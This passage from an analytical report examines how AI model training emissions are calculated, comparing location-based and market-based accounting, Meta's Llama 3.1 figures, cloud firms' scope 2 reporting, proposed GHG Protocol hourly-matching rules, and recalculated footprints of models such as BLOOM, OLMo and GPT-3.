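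How much carbon the purchase saves also depends on where and when the solar power is generated. Suppose the run raises emissions in Virginia by 600 g/kWh, while a new solar farm in California prevents only 100 g/kWh because solar power already meets most midday demand there. Even if the farm would not have been built without the developer's money, it prevents only 1,200 tonnes of emissions while the run causes 7,200, and the market-based figure is still zero.

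Google's figures show the effect of yearly matching. It calculates the renewable share of its electricity by adding up a year of purchases, on-site generation and the renewable part of the local grids, then dividing by its worldwide consumption. For 2025 the result was 100%. Google also measures the share of its consumption that carbon-free power covers in the same hour and on the same grid. *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises* (Cruz, 2026) puts that share at about 65% in 2025. Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* reports that Google started using certificates that record the hour of generation in the same year. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol has proposed making hourly matching a general rule.

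### The Llama 3.1 model card

Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1, a family of language models released in July 2024. They appear in *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card (the page of technical information that accompanies a model) that covers the three versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The card lists 39.3 million GPU-hours of training on H100 chips and assumes 700 W per chip. Meta estimates that the training produced 11,390 tonnes of location-based emissions and zero market-based emissions.

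The card gives neither the energy nor the carbon intensity, but multiplying the GPU-hours by the power gives the energy, and dividing the emissions by that energy gives the intensity.

| Model | GPU-hours (millions) | Energy at 700 W (MWh) | Location-based emissions (tonnes) | Implied intensity (g/kWh) | Market-based emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1.46 | 1,022 | 420 | 411 | 0 |
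| 70 billion parameters | 7.0 | 4,900 | 2,040 | 416 | 0 |
| 405 billion parameters | 30.84 | 21,588 | 8,930 | 414 | 0 |
| Total | 39.3 | 27,510 | 11,390 | 414 | 0 |

The implied intensity is the same for all three models apart from rounding, so Meta seems to have used one factor for all the training. That factor may be lower than 414 g/kWh. Meta describes the 700 W as "adjusted for power usage efficiency", although 700 W is the chip's rated power. If Meta also multiplied the energy by a PUE of 1.1, the intensity was about 376 g/kWh, close to the 2023 US average of 366.

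The card's link to its methodology doesn't settle the question. mrchrisadams (2024), a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, pointed out in *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint of training* that the link leads to a paper that appears to be about Google's training. For the previous generation, Llama 2, Meta used rated GPU power and left out cooling, networking and the rest of the server.

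If Llama 3.1's figures also leave out the rest of the server, the location-based total is too low. The example run's servers draw 1 kW for each accelerator. At that power, Llama 3.1's training would have emitted about 16,270 tonnes, 43% more than Meta's estimate. The market-based total would still be zero, as long as Meta bought certificates for the additional energy. When the market-based emission factor is zero, errors in power, hours and PUE don't change the total, so a total of zero doesn't show how efficiently a developer trained its model.

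Meta explains the zero by saying that it has had net zero emissions in its operations since 2020 and has matched all of its electricity with renewable energy. Only the matching affects the calculation, because companies may not subtract carbon credits from scope 2. Meta's *Environmental Data Index* (2025) therefore subtracts 50,000 tonnes of credits from the company's total on a separate line.

Zero is a fair reading of the market-based rules. Meta's *Independent Accountants Review Report* (2025) puts the company-wide scope 2 emissions for 2024 at 5,967,348 tonnes by location and 1,358 tonnes by market. The market-based figure is about 0.02% of the location-based one. Applying the same ratio to Llama 3.1's location-based emissions gives less than 3 tonnes.

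### What the largest cloud companies report

Google, Microsoft and Amazon have much larger market-based emissions than Meta, but these are still less than a quarter of their location-based emissions. The table gives each company's scope 2 figures. Its last column shows what the example run's market-based emissions would be if the company spread its clean power purchases evenly over all its electricity use.

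| Company | Period | Location-based (million tonnes) | Market-based (million tonnes) | Market-based share of location-based | Example run, market-based (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2025 | 21.82 | 3.74 | 17% | 820 |
| Google | 2025 | 15.15 | 2.82 | 19% | 890 |
| Microsoft | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.03 | 2.71 | 23% | 1,080 |
| Meta | 2024 | 5.97 | 0.001 | 0.02% | 1 |

The figures for Amazon, Google and Microsoft come from their 2026 reporting. Meta's come from its 2025 report and are a year older.

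All four companies give the market-based figure more prominence. Amazon's main table contains only the market-based figure, and the location-based one is in a footnote. In its 2025 sustainability report, Amazon says purchased electricity causes 5% of its carbon footprint. Using the location-based figure instead, with everything else unchanged, would raise that share to 22% and the whole footprint from about 81 to 99 million tonnes. Meta's data index lists emissions after "Contractual Instruments Applied" first, at 8.2 million tonnes across all scopes, and the location-based total of 15.6 million tonnes below it.

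Microsoft and Google list the location-based figure first in their tables but use the market-based figure in their totals. Google's announcement of its latest report, *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026), highlights a 2% fall in "operational emissions", which are scope 1 plus market-based scope 2. Google's electricity use rose 37% in the same year, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* (2026).

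Campaigners had already attacked this practice in 2025. Computer Weekly quotes Ressel, of the campaign group Kairos Fellowship, accusing Google of using carbon-free energy bought elsewhere "to obscure real emissions". Google rejected the criticism. It publishes both figures, so the dispute is about which one should be the main figure.

The company-wide ratios average over large differences between regions. Google's market-based emissions are 7% of its location-based emissions in North America and 84% in the Asia-Pacific region. If the example run's location-based figure were 4,800 tonnes in both places, its market-based figure would be about 320 tonnes in North America and 4,020 in Asia-Pacific. Microsoft's regional ratios differ by an even larger factor. Its location-based emissions in North America were 6.27 million tonnes and its market-based emissions 1,232 tonnes, while in Asia its location-based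 emissions were 3.14 million tonnes and its market-based emissions 2.05 million.

These differences help explain how a company can claim 100% renewable electricity and still report millions of tonnes of market-based emissions. Microsoft matched 34.5 of the 37.0 million MWh it used with renewable purchases and reached 100% by counting the renewable power already in the grids. If the remaining 2.5 million MWh had caused all 2.71 million tonnes that Microsoft reported, that electricity would have emitted almost 1,090 g/kWh, more than the average US coal plant. Some of the matched electricity must therefore have counted as having emissions. This is probably because surplus purchases in one market raise the worldwide percentage but can't cover consumption in another.

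The location-based figures also have errors, because they depend on the yearly factors described in earlier sections. For the year to June 2025, Microsoft used eGRID subregion factors based on 2023 data and, for most countries outside the United States, IEA factors based on 2022 data.

### Do the purchases change what power stations generate?

An existing wind farm runs whenever there is enough wind, whether or not anyone buys its certificates. In the residual-mix example, buying the certificates cuts the developer's reported emissions from 4,800 tonnes to zero, but the grid's power stations still emit 43,200 tonnes. At best, the purchase moves 4,800 tonnes into other customers' accounts.

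Certificates could still help if their price made new wind farms profitable. But if a certificate sells for $2 and a megawatt-hour of electricity for $40, certificates add only 5% to a wind farm's income, and an investor can't count on that price for 20 years. At $2 each, the certificates for the whole example run would cost $24,000.

*Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues, 2022) examined 115 companies that had set emissions targets in line with the Paris climate agreement. If the companies kept using certificates as before, 42% of their promised scope 2 cuts would not reduce real emissions. The 42% figure assumes that certificates lead to no additional renewable generation, a premise the study took from earlier research and did not test. The figure would be lower if certificate sales do pay for some new plants.

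Microsoft has largely accepted the objection. In February 2025 it stopped buying "spot" certificates (unbundled ones under short-term contracts) from existing projects. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) describes them as "non-additional" and says the company now prioritises investments that add new power to grids.

The decision had a large effect on Microsoft's reported emissions. The table shows the company's scope 2 emissions per unit of electricity used in the years before and after the change, and the emissions the example run would have at each rate.

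| | July 2023 to June 2024 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use (million MWh) | 29.8 | 37.0 |
| Location-based emissions (million tonnes) | 9.96 | 12.03 |
| Market-based emissions (million tonnes) | 0.26 | 2.71 |
| Example run, location-based (tonnes) | 4,000 | 3,900 |
| Example run, market-based (tonnes) | 100 | 880 |

Location-based emissions rose by 21%, slightly less than electricity use did. Market-based emissions grew more than tenfold, mostly because of the certificates Microsoft no longer counted. Microsoft's location-based intensity fell slightly, but someone who read only the market-based figures would think its power supply had become far dirtier.

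Defenders of market-based accounting argue that long-term contracts do pay for new plants. Wind and solar developers have to borrow most of the construction cost, and lenders are more willing to lend when a large company has agreed to buy the power for many years. In 2025 Google signed agreements for more than 12 GW of new clean energy, according to Brandt. Amazon counts 712 carbon-free projects in 30 countries with a capacity of 42 GW. A location-based figure gives a company no direct credit for such contracts, so one judged only on that figure would have less reason to sign them.

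The reply is much stronger for these contracts than for unbundled certificates, but signing a contract doesn't guarantee an additional plant. Some projects would have found another buyer or gone ahead without one, and others may never open. S&P Global (2026) reports that about half of the carbon-free capacity Microsoft has contracted is still in planning.

The two kinds of purchase also lower the market-based figure at different times. Unbundled certificates from an existing wind farm can lower a company's reported emissions in the same year. A contract for a new farm lowers them only after the farm starts generating, which may take several years. A company that switches from buying certificates from old plants to contracting for new ones can therefore report higher emissions in the meantime, as Microsoft has done.

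## Would the proposed accounting rules remove these errors?

Companies that follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol already report both a location-based and a market-based figure, but they have a lot of freedom in choosing which factors and certificates to use. In October 2025 the organisation that writes the protocol opened a consultation on stricter rules. For the example run, these would remove most of the location-based errors of region, hour and date, but only where good data are free. Many purchases that now bring the market-based figure to zero would no longer do so. Neither change is in force, and most respondents opposed the hourly rule for market-based figures.

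### How a company would choose its factor

GHG Protocol's *Public Consultation Scope 2* ranks location-based factors by region, then by time period, then by type. A company starts with the smallest region for which it can get a factor.

| Rank | Region | Types of factor allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | zone inside a balancing authority | consumption-based only |
| 2 | balancing authority or similar grid area | consumption-based or production-based |
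| 3 | whole synchronised grid, or the country if it has only one | consumption-based or production-based |

Within that region, the company uses the factor with the shortest period available, preferring hourly to monthly and monthly to yearly. A yearly factor for the local zone therefore outranks an hourly factor for the whole country. If the company still has a choice, it chooses a consumption-based factor over a production-based one. Companies could no longer use a national average in countries with several separate grids, including the United States, China and Japan. If the example run took place in Virginia, the company could not report the 4,392 tonnes calculated from the 2023 US average.

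The company must use the highest-ranked factor that is public, free and from a credible source, such as a government agency or grid operator. It may pay for a better one but doesn't have to. The factors also have to match the company's energy readings, so a company with hourly factors but only monthly bills can use monthly factors.

### Testing the location-based rules on the example run

The table applies the ranking to the example run's errors on the hypothetical grids in earlier sections. A plus sign means the usual estimate is too high.

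| Source of error | Size (tonnes) | With free hourly consumption-based factors for the zone | With only a yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average for two zones | −1,200 or +3,600 | removed | remains unless the factor covers the zone |
| Imports left out | −2,400 | removed | remains if the factor is production-based |
| Hour of use, constant load | +480 | removed | remains |
| Season of the run | +720 | removed | remains |
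| Age of the factor | +360 | removed | remains if the newest factor covers an earlier year |
| Publisher's method | up to 1,632 between official German factors | remains | remains |

The error in the last row would remain because the ranking doesn't specify how publishers should treat fuel supply, heat from power plants or grid losses. Hourly data have the same weakness, as the gap between two providers' estimates for Munich showed.

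The middle column also depends on what counts as a credible source. The draft's examples are government agencies, grid operators and registries. Miller, Pease and colleagues, who publish free hourly consumption-based intensities for every balancing area in the United States, are none of these. GHG Protocol has yet to define the term fully, and if it excludes such datasets, an American developer may have to fall back on official yearly factors. The draft allows for this, telling companies to use the newest yearly factor if all the free yearly factors predate the reporting period.

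The order of the ranking can also make an estimate worse. Because time period comes before type, an hourly production-based factor outranks a monthly consumption-based one for the same region. For the region that generates power at 100 g/kWh and imports a third of its supply at 700 g/kWh, the hourly production-based factor gives 1,200 tonnes for the example run if the mix is steady, while the monthly consumption-based factor gives the correct 3,600. Some respondents wanted consumption-based factors to come first for this reason. Their argument is stronger for a load as steady as a training run, because missing imports can cause a much larger error than ignoring hourly variation.

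Putting region before time is easier to defend. In the two-zone example, using the wrong region caused an error of at least 1,200 tonnes, compared with 480 tonnes from getting the hour of use wrong on the two-level grid. But the rule can still require the worse factor if the local one is old. Suppose a zone's only free factor is a yearly 430 g/kWh from two years ago, while the surrounding balancing authority has hourly data that average 370 g/kWh over the dates of the run. If the zone's true average for those dates is 340 g/kWh, the company would have to use the old local factor, which overstates the run's emissions by 1,080 tonnes, even though the newer regional data would overstate them by only 360.

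These rules apply to a company's yearly inventory, so they would not require a developer to recalculate the footprint on a model card. Someone estimating a single run could still follow the same ranking, and would need only the run's dates, location and total energy.

### What load profiles can and cannot fix

Many companies have only monthly or yearly electricity bills. Under the proposal, they could spread these totals over the hours using a load profile, a standard pattern based on how similar customers use power. The profile could come from one of the company's own similar sites, its supplier or a public database. For market-based figures, a company could also use a flat average, which divides the total equally among the hours.

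A flat profile suits a training run well if it covers the right dates, because the run's power is nearly constant. But if the company knows only the yearly total, a flat profile spreads the example run's energy over all 8,760 hours of the year. On a grid that averages 400 g/kWh over the year and 340 during the run, the estimate is 4,800 tonnes instead of 4,080. The calculation still has the seasonal error of 720 tonnes, even though it uses hourly factors.

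Some profiles would bring no improvement. GHG Protocol's list of public profiles includes the total hourly demand of a national grid or balancing authority. On a grid that doesn't trade power, demand has the same shape as generation, so this profile gives the same result as the yearly factor (5,280 tonnes on the two-level grid). Several respondents raised the general problem that two identical loads can get different results depending on the profile.

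### Hourly matching and deliverable power

The proposed market-based rules would require each certificate to come from the same hour as the electricity it covers (hourly matching) and from a plant that could plausibly supply the site.

GHG Protocol calls the second condition deliverability. In Europe, it would generally require the plant and the user to be in the same electricity price zone. For the United States, the draft leaves open whether to use eGRID's regions, a set of regions from the Department of Energy, or balancing authorities and wholesale markets. A plant in a neighbouring region could also qualify in hours when the price at the user's end is less than 1.05 times the price at the plant. If electricity costs $40 per megawatt-hour at a wind farm, the price at the data centre would have to be below $42. A small price difference suggests that the power lines between the two places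 have spare capacity.

The next table shows the example run under the present practice and under the proposal. Electricity without a valid certificate is counted at a residual mix intensity of 450 g/kWh.

| Certificates bought | Covered under the proposal (MWh) | Present figure (tonnes) | Proposed figure (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 MWh of solar power from a separate grid | 0 | 0 | 5,400 |
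| A year's output of a local solar farm that generates 12,000 MWh a year | 1,700 | 0 | 4,635 |
| Output of a larger local solar farm during the run | 5,000 | 0 | 3,150 |
| Local clean power in every hour of the run | 12,000 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the farm delivers 24 MW for ten hours a day, or 240 MWh. This is slightly more than the 230.4 MWh the run uses each day, so yearly matching covers the whole run. Hourly matching covers only the ten sunny hours, or 42% of the run's energy. To reach zero under hourly matching, the developer would also need batteries or wind, nuclear or hydro power.

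Companies could also no longer apply the grid average to uncovered electricity where no residual mix exists, as in most countries outside Europe. They would have to use a factor for fossil fuel power alone. For the United States in 2023, that factor was about 600 g/kWh based on EIA data, which would give roughly 7,200 tonnes for a run with no certificates. This is far above the run's share of the grid's emissions, so the rule would replace an underestimate with an overestimate until someone publishes a proper residual mix.

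Like the present rules, the proposal doesn't require new plants, so certificates from an old dam on the same grid would still count. Some respondents pointed out that the modelling studies that found benefits from hourly matching combined it with deliverability and new projects, while the proposal leaves out the requirement for new projects.

Smaller users would be exempt from hourly matching. GHG Protocol has not set a limit, but respondents most often suggested 50 GWh a year within one market region. Under that limit, a company that used 12 GWh for the example run and had no other large consumption in the region could keep using annual matching. A data centre that draws the same 9.6 MW all year uses 84 GWh, so it would have to match hourly.

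Google has been testing hourly matching for several years, including with certificates that record the hour of generation. With hourly matching, clean power covered about 65% of its electricity use in 2025, compared with 100% under yearly matching. At 65%, the example run would have 4,200 MWh uncovered, or 1,890 tonnes at 450 g/kWh. Google's 65% includes clean power that the grids already supply, and a company could claim only part of that under the proposal, so the run's reported emissions might well be higher.

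Few other companies can do the same yet. Respondents named Australia, Taiwan and the UK as places that have made progress with hourly certificates. They also mentioned a fund, led by the energy company LevelTen, that aims to support the certificates in 70 countries.

### How respondents answered

The consultation closed on 31 January 2026 with nearly 1,100 responses. GHG Protocol counts ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 as support, and ratings of 1 or 2 as little or no support, in the summary it published in July and revised in August.

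| Respondents | Ranking of factors: support | Ranking of factors: little or none | Hourly matching: support | Hourly matching: little or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 44% | 22% | 70% |
| Academics | 78% | 4% | 48% | 45% |
| Non-profit groups | 70% | 20% | 49% | 45% |
| Companies | 28% | 52% | 12% | 82% |
| Industry groups | 20% | 66% | 12% | 82% |
| Data and software providers | 91% | 0% | 81% | 19% |

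The totals depend heavily on who chose to answer. Companies gave 310 of the 715 answers on the ranking and 429 of the 909 on hourly matching, while academics gave only 23 and 31. Companies and data providers, the groups at opposite ends of the table, also have money at stake, since companies would pay data providers for the extra work. GHG Protocol had said beforehand that the consultation was not a vote.

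Support was much higher for defining an accessible factor as free, public and credible (80%) and for exemptions from hourly matching (76%). Deliverability had more support than hourly matching, but OneStop ESG's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* (2026) reports that 59% of 875 respondents opposed it.

### The main objections

Of the 458 respondents who rated the effort of the new location-based rules, 86% called it high. A site with monthly bills has 12 readings a year, while an hourly calculation needs 8,760, and a company with hundreds of rented offices may not be able to get hourly readings from its landlords. Supporters replied that much of the effort would come only once, when companies set up their systems. Exemptions could also spare most companies while leaving most of the electricity covered, since 7% of reporting companies buy more than 76% of it, according to data cited by one respondent.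 Effort is a weak objection for AI training in particular, because large data centres often have hourly readings already and the calculation for the example run needs only 1,250 intensities.

**Comparability.** Two companies on the same grid could report different emissions for the same electricity use if only one has hourly readings or pays for better data. On the two-level grid, one developer would report 4,800 tonnes for the example run and the other 5,280. Some governments also require national yearly factors, so a company might have to publish separate figures for them and for the Protocol. Supporters answered that a fixed ranking leaves companies less room to choose than they have now. This seems right for companies with the same data, but the gap between those with and without hourly readings would remain until the rest have hourly meters.

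Some respondents argued that hourly factors make little difference for a business that uses constant power. The 0.5% to 8% errors that Miller and colleagues found for data centres support this argument over a whole year, but it doesn't extend to the choice of region or to a single run of a few weeks. It also doesn't apply to hourly matching, which makes a large difference to a steady load because the load continues after solar generation stops.

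**Less clean power.** The most common objection to hourly matching, which 87% of its opponents chose, was that it would discourage companies from buying clean power, since some may stop trying if zero becomes too hard to reach. In a June 2026 open letter on the website of the environmental group CATF (2026), supporters of the proposal agreed that zero would be harder to reach, but called this "a strength rather than a defect" because progress towards it would be more credible. No large market has yet applied such a rule to company reports, so there is no experience to settle the point. Uncertainty about the rules may already be reducing purchases, however. Trellis' *What’s next for the GHG Protocol’s Scope 2 overhaul* quotes a former Schneider Electric executive who says that fewer companies have signed wind and solar contracts in 2026, partly because they are waiting for clear rules and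 partly because demand from data centres has raised prices.

### Where the process stands

GHG Protocol is now considering two market-based figures instead of one. *Independent Standard Board* (GHG Protocol, 2026), a summary of the board's meeting on 14 July, describes both. The first would require clean power from the same hour and region, and from additional plants. The second would keep yearly matching and wide or unlimited regions, so that more companies take part. Each would allow different public claims. A large majority of the board backed the idea in an informal poll, but the members have not decided whether companies would have to report both figures. If companies did report both, the example run with the larger solar farm could appear as 3,150 tonnes under the first and zero under the second, next to its location-based figure.

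GHG Protocol (2026) plans to hold the second consultation between April and June 2027, on a single draft that combines its company standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It plans to publish the final standard in the last quarter of 2028, instead of late 2027 as originally proposed. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) puts the consultation in 2026, which the joint plan with ISO contradicts. Companies may get several more years to adapt after publication. Of those that said when they could apply the new location-based rules, 46% chose a date after the 2030 reporting year. The present rules will almost certainly still apply to a training run in 2027.

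Large electricity users may have to publish hourly information sooner because of their climate targets. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks companies' targets against climate science, released the final text of the second version of its net zero standard in June 2026 (Holder, 2026, *'We think this is the sweet spot'*). According to Wright (2026), *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*, the standard will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour. Trellis describes hourly matching itself as optional for now, so companies apparently have to publish the percentage but don't have to reach a particular level. A company whose only load was the example run, supplied by the larger solar farm, would disclose 42% and could still report zero market-based emissions.

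## What do published training footprints show when compared?

Accounting rules such as the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's cover a company's yearly total, but developers who publish a footprint for a single model choose their own boundaries and carbon intensity. Two published totals can therefore differ widely even when the runs used similar amounts of electricity. Recalculating the totals with the same carbon intensity separates the effect of the grid from the effect of electricity use.

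### Ten published footprints

The table lists ten training runs. Rows marked "historical" are models from 2022 or earlier, trained on chips that are now several generations old. They are useful for comparing methods but are weak evidence of what training emits today. Where a source gives only some of the values, the others can be calculated from the formula.

| Run | Energy (MWh) | PUE | Factor (g/kWh) | Place and period of the factor | Emissions (tonnes) |
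|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (historical) | 86 | 1.12 | 545 | Google site in Taiwan, September 2019 | 47 |
| Meena (historical) | 232 | 1.09 | 415 | Google site in Georgia, December 2019 | 96 |
| GPT-3 (historical) | 1,287 | 1.10 | 429 | US average, 2020 | 552 |
| OPT (historical) | 355 | about 1.1 | 231 | grid of the data centre used | 82 |
| BLOOM (historical) | 433 | left out | 57 | France, source from 2020 | 25 |
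| OLMo 7B | 149 | included | 0 | hydroelectric supply of the LUMI supercomputer | 0 |
| OLMo 7B Twin | 114 | included | 614 | a second cluster | 70 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 157 | included | 331 | Texas, figure from the local utility | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21,588 | unclear | 414 | unnamed, close to the US average | 8,930 |
| Lucie 7B | 520 | 1.21 | 21.7 | France, 2024 | 11 |

The figures for GPT-3 and Google's T5 and Meena come from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021). Those for Meta's early OPT model come from *LLaMA* (2023), which introduced the first Llama models. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) calculated the BLOOM figures in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*. The OLMo rows come from *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*. The row for Lucie, a French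 model, is based on *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026).

GPT-3's energy use is better established than its emissions. OpenAI had published the number of arithmetic operations in the run, and it gave Patterson and colleagues the speed of its GPUs, their power draw including the rest of the system (330 W per GPU) and the data centre's PUE. But Patterson and colleagues had no carbon intensity for the Microsoft data centre that hosted the run, so they used the US average. Carbon intensity at Google's American sites ranged from 201 g/kWh in North Carolina in April 2020 to 478 g/kWh in Iowa that December. At those intensities, GPT-3's 1,287 MWh would have produced between 259 and 615 tonnes of emissions.

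BLOOM and Lucie were both trained on the Jean Zay supercomputer, but the carbon intensity used for BLOOM is 2.6 times the one used for Lucie. Luccioni and colleagues took 57 g/kWh for BLOOM from a 2020 source, while Léobet and colleagues used 21.7 g/kWh for Lucie, a figure for 2024. With the newer figure, BLOOM's 25 tonnes would fall to 9. The French grid may have become cleaner, but the two sources may also count different emissions. Léobet and colleagues also give 19.6 g/kWh for 2025, which would cut Lucie's operational emissions from 11.3 tonnes to 10.2.

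The zero for OLMo 7B is based on LUMI's own power supply rather than the surrounding Finnish grid, which averaged 68 g/kWh in 2025. At that intensity, the run would have caused about 10 tonnes of emissions.

Bahi and colleagues note that the providers of several recent frontier models have not published figures for the computing, energy or emissions of training. Meta is a partial exception. Its location-based emissions figure for its largest model rose from 291 tonnes for Llama 2 to 1,900 for Llama 3 and 8,930 for Llama 3.1. Meta has also disclosed emissions for Llama 4. Only outside estimates exist for OpenAI's GPT-4. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) puts its training at about 15,000 tonnes, the top of an earlier range of 12,000 to 15,000.

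### The same runs at one carbon intensity

The next table recalculates every run's emissions at 429 g/kWh, the US average that Patterson and colleagues used for GPT-3. Position 1 has the lowest emissions.

| Run | Published (tonnes) | Position | At 429 g/kWh (tonnes) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 0 | 1 | 64 | 3 |
| Lucie 7B | 11 | 2 | 223 | 8 |
| BLOOM | 25 | 3 | 186 | 7 |
| T5 | 47 | 4 | 37 | 1 |
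| OLMo 2 7B | 52 | 5 | 67 | 4 |
| OLMo 7B Twin | 70 | 6 | 49 | 2 |
| OPT | 82 | 7 | 152 | 6 |
| Meena | 96 | 8 | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-3 | 552 | 9 | 552 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,930 | 10 | 9,261 | 10 |

When the runs are ranked by electricity use instead of published emissions, only the two largest keep their positions. Lucie and BLOOM move from among the lowest emitters to just behind GPT-3 in electricity use, because their low emissions were mostly due to France's low-carbon grid. The three OLMo models, all the same size, also change order. The Twin has the highest published emissions of the three but used the least electricity.

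*LLaMA* makes the same adjustment with a US average of 385 g/kWh, to compare models as if they had all been trained in one data centre. Calculated with each model's own grid, BLOOM emitted 27 tonnes and OPT 82. At 385 g/kWh, BLOOM's total rises to about 182 tonnes and OPT's to about 137, which reverses their order.

Using the same carbon intensity for every model is right for comparing how much electricity models need, but it hides differences in their actual emissions. BLOOM's developers trained it on a cleaner grid, and a list that uses 429 g/kWh for every model doesn't reflect that. A table of footprints should therefore give the energy as well as the tonnes, so readers can make either comparison.

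Using a common emission factor also does not correct for differences in what the energy figures cover. BLOOM's 433 MWh is the rated power of its GPUs multiplied by their hours, excluding building overhead. With a PUE of 1.2, the figure becomes 520 MWh, the same as Lucie's, and both runs come to 223 tonnes. But Lucie's figure is based on metered electricity and includes processors and storage, so the match does not prove that the two runs used the same amount of energy.

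An outsider who has to guess the training location can make a much larger error. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* puts BLOOM at 220 tonnes instead of the published 50 to 80, and attributes the gap to its assumptions about location and electricity mix. The US average carbon intensity gives a similar figure for 520 MWh, so the energy estimate was not necessarily wrong.

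### Several totals for BLOOM

BLOOM's 25 tonnes is only the smallest of several published totals, which differ in what they cover.

| What the total covers | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| GPUs at rated power | 24.7 |
| GPUs, with a PUE of 1.2 | 30 |
| GPUs, plus idle servers, network, storage and cooling | 39.3 |
| All of the above, plus the manufacture of servers and GPUs | 50.5 |
| All of the above, plus the project's other experiments | 123.8 |

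Luccioni and colleagues metered the part of Jean Zay that trained BLOOM to find the power used by everything except the computation itself. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kW. Turning on the servers and leaving them idle added 64 kW, and training added another 109 kW, bringing the total to 200 kW. They then added the power for idle servers and infrastructure to the GPUs' rated power. This probably counts some electricity twice, because a GPU's rated power already includes what it draws when idle. Multiplying the metered 200 kW by the 118 days of training gives about 568 MWh, or 32 tonnes instead of the 39 their method gives.

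*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the same run, put the total at 81 tonnes with the same energy use and grid factor. If its figures for the GPUs and manufacturing also matched the later ones, idle power would account for about 45 tonnes, three times the later estimate.

On a clean grid, whether to count manufacturing matters as much as the grid factor. Léobet and colleagues calculated that each H100 at Jean Zay causes 36.7 g of CO2e per hour of use, of which 46% comes from manufacturing, refrigerant leaks and the emergency generators. Lucie's 574,564 GPU-hours therefore caused 21.1 tonnes in total, compared with the 11.3 tonnes of operational carbon in the table. For Olmo 3, trained on much dirtier grids, manufacturing made up only about 170 of the 4,251 tonnes that Morrison and colleagues reported. That total is more than eight times the 493 tonnes from the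 team's previous series of models, mostly because the models were larger and the development process was much longer.

### The 284-tonne estimate for architecture search

Later work has corrected the best-known footprint in AI more than any other. It is for a neural architecture search, in which a program tests thousands of model designs to find a good one. Google researchers had used such a search to find the Evolved Transformer, a language model design. In 2019, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated that this search would emit 284 tonnes of CO2 equivalent if run on common GPUs in an average US data centre.

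Patterson and colleagues, whose team included everyone who ran the search, put the actual emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. The table shows their corrections in order.

| What they corrected | 2019 estimate | Actual search | Effect on emissions | Running total (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | full-size models | small stand-in models | divided by 18.7 | 15.2 |
| Hardware | 117,780 hours on P100 GPUs at 189 W | 32,633 hours on Google's own chips at 208 W | divided by 3.3 | 4.6 |
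| Building (PUE) | 1.58 | 1.10 | divided by 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Grid factor | 423 g/kWh, US average | 431 g/kWh, Georgia in the month of the search | raised by 2% | 3.2 |

The misunderstanding about method accounts for 269 of the 281 tonnes removed, or 96%. The Google researchers had tested each design on a small version of the model, which cut the computation per training step by a factor of 2.3, and had used an eighth of the data per step. Their paper gave these details in a different section from the number of steps, so outsiders could easily miss them. The 96% share somewhat overstates the effect of method, because that correction came first, when the total was still large. The fourth column, which doesn't depend on the order of corrections, shows that hardware also made a large difference and the building a modest one.

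The grid factor contributed almost nothing only because Georgia's grid happened to be close to the national average. The search used about 7.5 MWh. In Iowa in December 2020, its emissions would have been 3.6 tonnes at the grid's 478 g/kWh, or 0.6 tonnes at Google's "net" figure of 80 g/kWh. Google calculates the net figure by subtracting the clean power it bought on the same grid in the same hour, an early form of hourly matching. Patterson and colleagues report gross and net emissions for each model. The two are equal for T5, Meena and GPT-3, but for Google's Switch Transformer they are 72 tonnes gross and 59 net.

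Most of Patterson and colleagues' team worked at Google, which had an interest in a lower number. But their corrections rest on specific facts about the search, and the original paper on the search supports the most important of them. The mistake was understandable. They conclude that developers should publish their own energy use, because outsiders struggle to reconstruct it later.

Press reports introduced a second error by treating Strubell and colleagues' 284 tonnes as the emissions from training one language model, although the result of a search is normally used for many models. Training a Transformer of the kind in the study on eight P100 GPUs caused about 0.14 tonnes of emissions in an average US data centre, roughly 2,000 times less. The design found by the search also saved an estimated 48 tonnes when Google trained Meena. Bahi and colleagues' 2026 review still likens the emissions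 of a search to those of several cars over their lifetimes, adding only that later work refined the estimates.

### The Hugging Face study

*Hugging Carbon* is the largest attempt so far to estimate training emissions. Hugging Face hosts more than two million repositories, but most are copies, conversions or little-used models. The study therefore covers only the 5,227 distinct models with more than 5,000 downloads by August 2025. Training them emitted an estimated 60,000 ± 24,000 tonnes of CO2e.

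Almost no developers had published the data needed for the calculation. The researchers searched model cards, configuration files and technical reports for the 5,227 models and found the following.

| Information published | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Total training emissions | 292 | 5.6% |
| Type of GPU | 955 | 18.3% |
| Training time | 179 | 3.4% |
| Training region | 54 | 1.0% |
| Electricity use | 15 | 0.3% |
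| Grid emission factor | 5 | 0.1% |

Only 2,422 repositories on the platform fill in the emissions field, and another 126 mention energy or emissions in their descriptions. Together they make up less than 0.2% of all repositories.

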